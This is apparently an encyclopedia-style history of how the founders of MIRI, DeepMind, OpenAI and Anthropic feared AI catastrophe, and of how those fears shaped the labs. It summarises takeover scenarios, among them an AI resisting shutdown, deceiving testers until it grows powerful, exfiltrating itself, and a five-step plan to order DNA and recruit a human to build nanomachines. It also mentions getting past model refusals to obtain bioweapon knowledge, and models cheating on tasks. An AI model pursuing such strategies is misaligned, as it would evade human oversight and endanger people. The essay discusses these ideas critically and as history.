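# Catastrophes feared by the founders of early AI labs, and how those fears shaped the labs

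## The three kinds of catastrophe the founders had in mind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can. Four organisations founded between 2000 and 2021 aimed to build AGI or something beyond it: the Singularity Institute, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Founders at each warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and several thought it might kill everyone.

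The founders feared different things, which partly explains why they started labs to build a technology they considered dangerous. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control has a reason to slow down, while someone who fears that a rival will build it first and use it to rule the world has a reason to start a competing lab quickly. Many of the founders had both fears, and also feared that terrorists or hostile states would use AI as a weapon.

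Labs define AGI differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is narrower than "any intellectual task". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Most of the founders' scenarios for human extinction require superintelligence or something close to it, but their scenarios about weapons do not.

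### From capability to harm

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, groups the dangers of AI into categories in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). The categories include the founders' main fears, and he describes how several of them could unfold.

Catastrophic misuse means people using AI to cause mass harm. For example, a person who wants to kill on a large scale but has no training could get past the refusals of a model that knows as much virology as a specialist. He could then buy equipment available to ordinary buyers, and make and release a pathogen before anyone notices. The model would supply only knowledge, so the danger depends on how much a lack of knowledge was holding attackers back. Barak thinks it may hold them back most with biological weapons. Chemical, radiological and nuclear attackers face harder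 physical obstacles, because they must get the materials, make the weapon and deliver it, all without being detected. He treats model refusals as a way to gain time, because freely downloadable models keep improving, and he would use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks early and produce vaccines fast. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks. AI makes coding cheaper, including fixing bugs, so he expects it to help defenders more than attackers in the end, though attackers may adopt it sooner.

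Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes in a way they cannot stop or reverse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, and Nate Soares tell such a story at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), about an AI named Sable. In Barak's summary, Sable develops a desire to escape, manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire, and gets copies of itself out of the lab. It then creates a virus, and people desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to the physical world. It uses these to raise its own intelligence further and eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

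Barak finds this less believable than the scenario in *AI 2027*, which relies less on a sudden leap. In that scenario, each generation of models helps to build the next, and the faults grow from one generation to another. He also doubts that present models are on either path. He argues that their failures are related to the task, as when a model cheats on it or pursues it too eagerly, and that models do not generally pretend to do one job while pursuing an unrelated goal. This judgement matters because it implies that developers can use one model to watch another without the two colluding. But Barak accepts that hidden goals could emerge as models grow more capable, and that testing for them will get harder.

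Concentration of power means that one person, company or state uses AI to dominate the rest. Lab founders worried that a company would reach AGI first and use it for AI research. The company's lead would then grow, because its best researchers would be machines it could copy. Eventually whoever ran the company would have more money, better technology and better intelligence than any government, and no electorate or court could remove them. Barak describes how a government could instead concentrate power by replacing officials with AI systems that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign when ordered to go after its opponents. Legislators and judges would be unable to keep up, having adapted to AI more slowly than the executive.

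The remedies conflict. The risks of misuse and runaway systems are reasons to keep the strongest models in few hands, but the risk of dictatorship is a reason to spread them widely. Barak calls this the axis of control against distribution and thinks neither extreme is likely to end well. A new lab weakens a would-be monopolist but also adds a competitor to the race, which leaves everyone less time to make the systems safe.

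### Where the ideas came from

These fears all predate the labs. The oldest argument behind them comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

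The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. If each generation gains only half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches twice the first, and there is no explosion. Whether improvements become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them is an empirical question that the definition of an ultraintelligent machine can't settle. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) opens with Good's paragraph and treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem. This shows that at least one founder built on Good, but it is weak evidence about what motivated him in 2000, because he wrote the paper thirteen years after helping to start the Singularity Institute.

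Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," though people now remember it mostly as a warning. Readers could find in it a reason to hurry as well as a reason to be afraid, and both turn up again in the labs.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, clearly stated the fear of misuse in his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He traced his unease to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals, because they would require only knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations. The products of these newer technologies might also copy themselves, so that one accident or attack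 could keep spreading. Some readers focused on a passage Joy quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about machines taking over from people, but The Register (2000) objected that Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication. Joy proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work, the opposite of the course that founders of AI labs chose.

Joy worried about what people would do with machines. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, explained in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) why a machine might be dangerous even if nobody intends harm. His example was a robot built to play chess. If the robot chooses its actions to win as much as possible, it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. More computing power would improve its moves, so it also has a reason to acquire more, including by breaking into other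 machines and copying itself there. Almost any other goal would give a machine the same reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, unless its designers deliberately counteracted them. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the machine plans ahead and ranks every action by its effect on a lasting goal, which a system that completes a limited task and stops does not do.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, combined these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). He accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion and a version of Omohundro's argument, and added that good behaviour in testing proves little, because a weak system has a strong reason to cooperate until it is powerful enough not to. He also argued that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a lead no one else could overcome. This links loss of control to concentration of power, since such a lead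 could allow the project's leaders to rule the world, or the system itself to do so if they failed to control it.

Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Sam Altman praised the book on his blog in February 2015. They announced OpenAI that December. The book can't have influenced the founding of DeepMind, whose founders started the company four years before the book came out and had already sold it to Google by then.

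| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965–66 | Good sets out the intelligence explosion |
| 2000 | Joy's essay appears; Yudkowsky and two backers found the Singularity Institute |
| 2008 | Omohundro publishes *The Basic AI Drives* |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind; Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others found OpenAI as a non-profit |
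| 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff, among them Dario and Daniela Amodei, found Anthropic |

Musk founded another lab, xAI, in 2023. By then ChatGPT was on the market and general AI had become an industry, so xAI belongs to a later period. It is relevant to the early labs mainly because of a lawsuit.

### The trial, and how far to trust the evidence

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years. He later sued the company, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed a shared plan to keep it a non-profit, and he sued Microsoft, its largest backer, for helping them. OpenAI's side replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever and that Musk wanted to weaken a competitor. His complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 April that he had dropped the fraud claims just before trial, leaving only breach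 of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They found that any harm to him came before the cut-off dates, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives as August 2021, August 2022 or November 2021, depending on the count. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits. Neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose.

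Musk announced an appeal at once, but it had made little progress by late summer. A losing party can normally appeal only from a final judgment, and the May ruling is not yet one because antitrust claims from the same lawsuit are still pending. On 19 May Musk asked the court to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal commentary written after 10 August, found that the court had not done so and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Gonzalez Rogers had expressed doubts about the antitrust claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but had not dismissed them. On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, as mediator. His brief includes every claim without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

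Headlines about xAI's appeal concern a different case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. A San Francisco judge dismissed that suit in February and again in June. Blumberg reported the notice of appeal for Bloomberg in July 2026, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*.

For a historian, the documents matter more than the verdict. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted hundreds of items of evidence, including private messages that the founders never meant to publish. They touch on the fear of a Google DeepMind monopoly and the worry inside OpenAI in 2017 that Musk "could become a dictator", as Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* recounts. But the trial was a poor place to examine these fears, because Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that existential risk was outside its scope. The exhibits therefore show what the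 founders wrote about catastrophe mostly in passing, in the course of a fight over money and control.

Notes and emails from the time are still the best evidence, because they include things no founder would put in a mission statement. In September 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026), in its report of 27 April, called the notes the most damaging single piece of evidence for Musk's charge of deceit. But such lines become public because an opponent in a lawsuit searched for them, and one entry may record a passing mood rather than a settled motive. The judge quoted the notes in the January order that sent the case to trial, but that order did not find that Brockman had deceived anyone. Co-founders' emails to Musk about the dangers of AI also need to be read with caution, because the lab needed his money.

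Public statements are less reliable evidence of what founders feared. A founder who warns that AGI could end the world is also telling recruits that no other job matters as much and telling donors that the money is urgent. Still, a person can want power and also be frightened. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance organisation, went too far when he dismissed the idealism altogether, telling Axios after the verdict, "It's power." Better evidence is what a founder gave up because of the fear, whether money, control or a release date.

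Recollections are the weakest evidence, even under oath. Altman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI began partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to AP. He was a defendant speaking more than ten years after the founding, and his opponent was the person who had wanted control. The 2017 messages confirm that OpenAI's leaders had this worry by then. The 2015 emails are better evidence than his testimony on whether it was a reason to found the lab.

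## The Singularity Institute: from building an AI to warning against it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. He had met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropians' mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would let humans overcome their biological limits. The founders used "Singularity" to mean the creation of minds smarter than human ones, and they wanted it soon. They planned to write a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own design until it surpassed its makers.

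Yudkowsky already feared that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity. He thought a superintelligence would be too wise to go wrong, so he worried that it would be built too late.

### The 2001 plan

In June 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length design for an AI that would help people and not harm them. He assumed a "hard takeoff", in which a self-improving system goes from modest ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, then develops nanotechnology and gains almost absolute physical power. He assumed this partly as a safety margin, as an engineer might design a bridge for ten times the expected traffic, but he also thought it the most likely outcome.

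Eliezer Yudkowsky saw no harm in a powerful AI if it was friendly. It might become a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in the solar system, which would make it physically impossible to hurt anyone without their consent. He argued that people abuse power because evolution gave them the tendency to do so, and that a designed mind need not have it.

Yudkowsky argued that cheaper computing makes an AI easier to build, because brute force can replace understanding, but doesn't make its goals easier to get right. Each year of delay would therefore let less careful people into the field, until any good hacker could build an AI. So he wanted a friendly AI built soon after computers could first run one. He dismissed Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research because there was no "we" able to give it up, and a ban would hand the work to states and groups that ignored it. He also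 opposed regulation. He thought legislators would demand unbreakable rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and that no court could check whether a program's goals were sound.

In the plan, Yudkowsky also estimated that even a hurried project would spend at most a tenth as much programming effort on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. This made racing look reasonable, because if he was right, a careful team would lose little time to a careless one.

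### The change of mind

Yudkowsky gave up this view in late 2002, by his own account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He had worked out what the AI designs he proposed in 1997 would have done if anyone had built them, and concluded that they would have killed everyone.

Yudkowsky's idea of intelligence had changed. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at good goals, but he now thought of intelligence as the power to steer the world towards any goal. Very few possible goals leave room for human beings, he reasoned, so a designer who did not know exactly how to give an AI one of those few would almost certainly fail. A more powerful AI would only pursue the wrong goal more thoroughly. Being more careful than rival projects would not help, because the best of several inadequate projects would still kill everyone. He wrote that he had constructed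 clever arguments for accepting the risk, but that the risk was real anyway.

Yudkowsky wrote this recollection six years later, when the lesson was central to his work, and he may have compressed a slower change into one moment. But he gave up status by admitting that he wasn't ready to write code, which supports his account. Researchers and donors in the field respected people who were ready, and he wrote that anyone who admitted otherwise saw his status drop "like a depleted uranium balloon". From then on he wanted a precise definition of "friendly" and a mathematical proof, probably checked by computer, that the program is friendly when it starts and tries to stay friendly as it rewrites itself.

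Shane Legg, who would co-found DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments under the 2008 essay. He wrote that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on doing it first would probably lose, and its work would make no difference. Yudkowsky answered that friendliness was not a separate task to finish first, because working on it meant working on AGI while ruling out the unstable designs. He added that nobody could see what the problem required while focused on rivals and time pressure. Legg replied that his point still held, because a small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, and a careless winner would be just as deadly to those who had waited. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, gave a better answer, though it would make the institute depend on the goodwill of the leading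 labs. He wrote that a theory of friendliness could still matter if the people who developed it persuaded whoever was about to win to stop and use it.

### The 2008 scenario

Yudkowsky described the danger for a wider audience in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The chapter first explains how well-meaning programmers could give an AI the wrong goal. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had suggested training machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices, and then making it their basic motive to produce what they recognised. Yudkowsky argued that such a machine might also classify a tiny drawing of a smile as happiness. A weak AI could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work, but an AI powerful enough to rearrange matter might fill the galaxy with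 microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied that the example misrepresented how learning from reward works, and proposed that people's expressed agreement should keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness.

The chapter then turns to the physical world. An AI that exists only as software on a computer has no hands, and many readers took comfort in that. Yudkowsky sketched a way for it to get some:

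1. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design DNA whose proteins will do particular jobs in a chemical reaction.
2. It emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make such molecules to order and post them to customers. Some already promised delivery within 72 hours.
3. It pays, blackmails or tricks someone into receiving the vials and mixing them.
4. The proteins assemble into a crude molecular machine that can take instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker beside the beaker.
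5. That machine builds a better one, and so on up to full nanotechnology, meaning machines that construct things molecule by molecule.

He guessed that the laboratory work might take about a week. A week would feel like about 19,000 years to a mind running a million times faster than a human one, so such a mind would be eager to find a faster method.

The scenario assumes that the AI can communicate with the outside world, that it can find a human accomplice who doesn't ask what the vials are for, and that laboratories will make whatever is ordered. The first two assumptions are plausible for a system with an internet connection and money. As for the third, many suppliers have since begun to compare orders with the genes of known pathogens, which would catch a copied virus but could easily miss a new design.

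The chemistry is harder to accept. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, largely solved the prediction of protein shapes in 2020, which makes the opening of the story look less fanciful than it did in 2008. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 experimentally measured structures, and knowing a protein's shape is far from enough to predict how a mixture of invented proteins will behave. The AI in the story predicts this correctly with hardly any failed experiments. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley had also argued that general-purpose molecular assemblers were impossible. His objection applies more to the end of the scenario than to its beginning, since living cells already build proteins from instructions.

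Yudkowsky said that he had made the scenario up and that a smarter mind would probably find a better route. Showing that one step of the scenario would fail therefore doesn't refute his argument, but this also makes the argument hard to test, because he can always appeal to an unknown better route. His case depends on a more general assumption, that one AI could become so much more capable than everybody else, so quickly, that nobody would have time to respond.

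### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, challenged that assumption when Yudkowsky circulated a draft. In a message to the Extropians' list, *Two draft papers* (Hanson, 2006), he wrote that he got stuck on the idea that "a single relatively isolated AI system" could suddenly go from negligible to overwhelming power. Yudkowsky had pointed out that people cannot redesign their brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its code from scratch. Hanson replied that code is only one part of what lets an AI improve, just as genes are one part of evolution and beliefs are one part of human progress. He argued that all three systems have some parts that are easy to change and others that are hard, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why the hard parts would become easy to change in an AI.

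Hanson argued that where knowledge builds up in many small pieces, growth happens in the largest group that can share the pieces. Genes spread through a species, so no single family evolves far ahead of it. People share ideas through language and trade, so no small group can out-invent the world economy for long. By the same reasoning, an AI's discoveries should spread to other AIs and to people, by copying or by sale. To outgrow the rest of the world, a lone AI would need to be far better at producing knowledge than everyone else combined, and would also need to find it vastly easier to share knowledge within itself than with outsiders. Hanson argued that a modest advantage in sharing wouldn't be enough, because a person can already share ideas within his own head far more easily than with others, yet most innovation still comes from many people together.

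The published chapter uses an example from physics to argue that AI could advance quickly. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite, layer by layer, until it sustained a chain reaction. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further atomic splittings that each splitting causes. If *k* is 0.9994, one splitting leads to about 1,700 in all and the reaction dies out. At 1.0006, the figure for Fermi's pile, the reaction doubled every two minutes. The physicists had added material at a steady pace, but the pile's behaviour changed completely when *k* passed one. Yudkowsky suggested that self-improvement might behave similarly, with each improvement making slightly more than one further improvement possible. Observers who had watched years of slow AI research would have no reason to expect the sudden acceleration.

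The analogy shows that steady effort can produce a sudden change, but not that AI has such a threshold or that *k* would stay above one after the system had used up its easiest improvements.

Yudkowsky's other example was human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the selection pressure on them never suddenly increased, yet humans went to the Moon. He took this as evidence that small changes in a mind can have enormous effects. Hanson could use the same history to support his own view, because humans pulled ahead once they could pass on what they learned, which made the group that shared knowledge much larger.

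The two men debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, and the institute collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for the sudden leap. Yudkowsky answered Hanson's point about sharing by arguing that AIs of different designs could not use each other's insights, just as one person cannot install another's skill. He also argued that economic history was a poor guide because the same human brain had produced all of it, whereas an AI would be changing the thing that does the inventing. In 2017 he added the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without human games and within days beat the version that had defeated a world champion. Hanson thought that success at one board game was little evidence of general ability.

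Neither side persuaded the other. A writer on Econlib, an economics website, agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that he took the prospect so seriously. Later events have partly supported both sides. The leading labs have stayed close together, borrowing one another's methods and hiring one another's staff, as Hanson's rule predicts. But their systems gained a wide range of abilities from a fairly simple method applied on a huge scale, whereas Hanson had expected general ability to need many separately developed parts. It is still unknown whether an AI that did all its own research would take off.

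### Theory, secrecy and a call to stop

The institute now had a reason not to build anything until it had a theory. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a friendly AI should aim, roughly, at what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was not persuaded that the theory was needed. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he wrote that the basic argument had always seemed to him to skip important steps.

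In January 2013 the organisation became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and concentrated on mathematical questions, such as how a program should reason about a copy of itself or about facts it has not had time to compute. That October Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and his colleagues to find out why they worked this way. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him saying that he and two friends often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. One of the friends was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

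In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its research unpublished unless someone made a positive case for releasing it. Its director, Nate Soares, reasoned that a real insight into how minds work might help others build a dangerous AI before anyone could build a safe one. He also thought secrecy would let researchers follow an idea without first worrying about who might read it. But a group that publishes nothing finds it harder to recruit and raise money. Outsiders also couldn't check the work, and they can't tell whether the secrecy kept anything dangerous from spreading. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the main line of research behind the policy had largely failed.

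After this failure, MIRI's remaining option was persuasion. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments should halt the race to superintelligence worldwide. That November, MIRI's policy researchers published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI and track the chips that provide it. MIRI was still calling for a worldwide halt at the start of 2026.

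This is close to what Joy had proposed in 2000 and Yudkowsky had called practically impossible in 2001. Part of Yudkowsky's objection is weaker now, because the strongest systems need enormous data centres and chips from a handful of manufacturers, which inspectors can find. The rest still applies, because if computing and training methods keep getting cheaper, the limit has to become stricter every year, and a treaty that works against large companies may not work against the lone hacker he worried about.

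### The Summits and Thiel's money

While the institute was giving up on building an AI, it was bringing together people who wanted to build one. From 2006 to 2012 it ran the Singularity Summit, a conference that began at Stanford University. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, helped start the Summit and gave the institute more than $1 million over the years.

Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco, when they were looking for money for DeepMind. Hassabis has since said in interviews that they went largely to meet Thiel. In his account, he went to a party at Thiel's house and talked to Thiel about chess, which Thiel had played seriously, instead of pitching the company like everyone else, and Thiel invited him back the next day. In other later accounts, Yudkowsky introduced them. These recollections may have been embellished in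 retelling, but Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, did become one of DeepMind's first investors.

Sam Altman went further in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic who wanted OpenAI stopped, so he had reason to exaggerate, but he had a point at least about DeepMind's funding.

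## DeepMind's founding and its conditions for selling to Google (2009–2014)

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis met in 2009 at University College London. Legg, a mathematician from New Zealand, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a computer game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. In November 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family who had helped start a counselling helpline for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London. Legg already thought AI was the greatest risk of the century and would probably reach human level within about twenty years.

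### Legg's Halloween scenario

Later accounts say that Legg and Hassabis bonded over a lecture Legg gave in 2009. Legg lectured to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October that year. David Wood, who chaired the meeting, described it two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (2009). Wood does not mention Hassabis, so Legg and Hassabis may have bonded over a different talk, but the post is a good record of what Legg feared in the year they met.

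The talk's announcement on the events site Upcoming ended with the question of whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. Legg's last slide was a forecast for the early 2020s that he called the Halloween Scenario. He assumed that desktop computers would by then perform a million billion calculations a second (a petaflop). Researchers would have powerful algorithms for training layered neural networks, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be building brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster. An algorithm that was almost as capable as a person when run on a desktop would suddenly be running on one of these supercomputers. Meanwhile, people working on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's programme for making AI safe, did not expect to have a practical theory in time.

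Legg's evidence was thin. One program, MC-AIXI, had learned noughts and crosses and a simple version of Pac-Man without any built-in strategy, and its makers were starting to teach it draughts. He had also asked neuroscientists whether they would understand the brain's reward learning by 2020. They typically said it would happen well before then, but specialists are often too hopeful about their own field.

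Legg's scenario still has an advantage over the one Yudkowsky had published a year earlier, because it does not require the machine to rewrite itself. The sudden jump in ability comes from people moving the machine to a bigger computer, so Hanson's doubts about self-improving code matter less. But Legg had to assume that a thousand times more computing power would make a nearly human mind superhuman, not just faster.

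He was about right on the hardware, since Frontier, the first officially confirmed supercomputer of that speed, began running in 2022. He was also right that many groups would be pursuing AGI by then without a theory of how to make it safe. But their best systems came from training on vast amounts of text, and the labs used very large computers from the start. The systems' abilities grew from one training run to the next, rather than jumping overnight when somebody moved a finished system from a desktop to a supercomputer.

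### The 2011 interview

In 2011 Legg answered questions about AI risk that an interviewer was emailing to researchers. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster halted progress. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and put an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens.

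The interviewer also asked how likely "badly done" AI was to cause human extinction. Legg replied that it depended on the period. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The website tianpan.co (2026) presents this range as Legg's probability of catastrophe from advanced AI, in a summary of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. That probably overstates Legg's view, because the question assumed that the AI was badly done.

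Legg's other answers suggest why he put AI first, though he did not explain his ranking directly. If a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of people, he expected it to do so efficiently, so he thought prolonged human suffering unlikely. He expected the team that built a human-level system to scale it up well beyond human ability, after which the machine would probably start to improve itself. He did not know how fast the self-improvement would go. It could be very fast, or impossible if each addition of computing power yielded less intelligence than the last.

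He thought too few people were aware of the risk, but he also feared that if large companies or governments noticed it and began to panic in secret, they might start an arms race. He thought more money would not help much until researchers took seriously the idea of human-level AI within their lifetimes.

Legg explained why he would build AGI anyway when he answered a question about whether safety should come first. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so abstract reasoning about how to make one safe would be shaky. If he was right, a worried researcher had to learn how AGI works, and the surest way was to help build it. One reader objected that researchers could study possible designs, check which were safe and build only those. That would be better if anyone could check a design before building it, but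 Legg doubted that anyone could.

When asked which milestone would mean human-level AI was within five years, Legg suggested a machine that could learn a wide range of games from what it saw and carry its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's early research had much the same aim. In 2013 its researchers trained a program to play Atari games from the images on the screen, but they trained it separately for each game, so it did not carry its understanding from one to another.

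Legg's forecast has changed little. In December 2025, as chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 in the company's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He had also named 2028 in 2011, although "minimal AGI" may be an easier target than the human-level machine he was asked about then.

### What Hassabis and Suleyman wanted

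Hassabis wanted to build AGI chiefly as a scientific tool. According to tianpan.co's summary of Mallaby's book, he hoped it would help him understand the universe, consciousness and the origin of life. He accepted that AGI could be dangerous, but he left fewer statements than Legg about how it would cause harm. His fear shows mainly in his ideas about who should build AGI and under what conditions.

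Suleyman was more concerned with institutions and with present problems such as poor health care and unfair treatment. *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's biography on the forum LessWrong, describes him as the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. These portraits are much weaker evidence than Legg's 2011 answers, because they come from a book published sixteen years after the founding, when Suleyman had left and was running Microsoft's AI division.

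At least one early investor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, came to DeepMind because he was concerned about the dangers of AI. He was looking for AI companies that he thought should hear the arguments about safety. He recalls approaching Hassabis after a conference talk in early 2011 and starting a conversation that eventually led him to invest.

### Hassabis's retreat and Sutskever's bunker

Hassabis thought AGI would be safest if one team built it. According to a passage of Mallaby's book quoted in *Book review*, he imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre, where they would work only on producing a safe superintelligence. He occasionally returned to the idea in conversation. Mallaby compares the centre to Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory where American scientists designed the atomic bomb, and to the space station in *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted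 boy who has to save humanity and with whom Hassabis strongly identified.

The plan was a response to the danger that a careful lab could lose a race to a careless one, which Legg had warned Yudkowsky about in 2008. A single team with no serious rival could take as long as it needed. Mallaby calls this the "singleton" scenario, using Bostrom's word for a world in which one agent makes the most important decisions.

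This only works if the leading team is far enough ahead. If making AGI safe takes two years and the nearest rival is one year behind, the rival will build AGI before the safety work is finished. The team must also recognise that it is close to AGI early enough to withdraw, and the best researchers must agree to work for one leader. Secrecy could also fail, as it did at Los Alamos, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested a copy in 1949, four years after the first American test.

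The plan also does nothing to prevent concentration of power, because it would leave the most powerful technology in the world with a few unelected scientists and whoever hired them.

DeepMind did not keep the lead the plan needed. Musk and others started OpenAI as a rival in 2015, and *Book review* says that DeepMind fell behind for a while around 2019 because it underestimated the gains from training larger models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." He could no longer expect DeepMind to be the only lab building advanced AI, but he still preferred that there be few. When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, he argued that a few leading labs whose heads knew one another offered some hope, and that after a moratorium the world would depend on "random actors".

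Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described a different kind of refuge in 2023 when he told his researchers, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He added that nobody would have to go in. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, take the story from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. In their account, Sutskever reasoned that governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology and that the scientists would need protection. Hao heard about the remark from a researcher who was there, and according to Futurism, two other people present confirmed that Sutskever mentioned a bunker.

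Hassabis wanted seclusion so that scientists could finish AGI without hurrying, while Sutskever wanted a bunker to protect scientists who had already finished it and might be attacked. A bunker would have been poor protection against a determined government, which could cut off the electricity or seize the data centre. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, and neither lab is known to have built such a refuge. Some colleagues may not have taken the bunker literally, but the remark still suggests that OpenAI's chief scientist expected his lab to finish clearly ahead, as Hassabis had once expected of DeepMind.

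### The sale to Google

By 2013 DeepMind's founders were deciding whether to sell. According to *Book review*, Peter Thiel, an early backer, had declined to invest more by late 2012, and Hassabis disliked spending his time raising money. But Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation in *1843* magazine, reports that the company had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by making games. Both accounts may be true, since DeepMind could have had enough money to survive but not enough for the computers that AGI would need.

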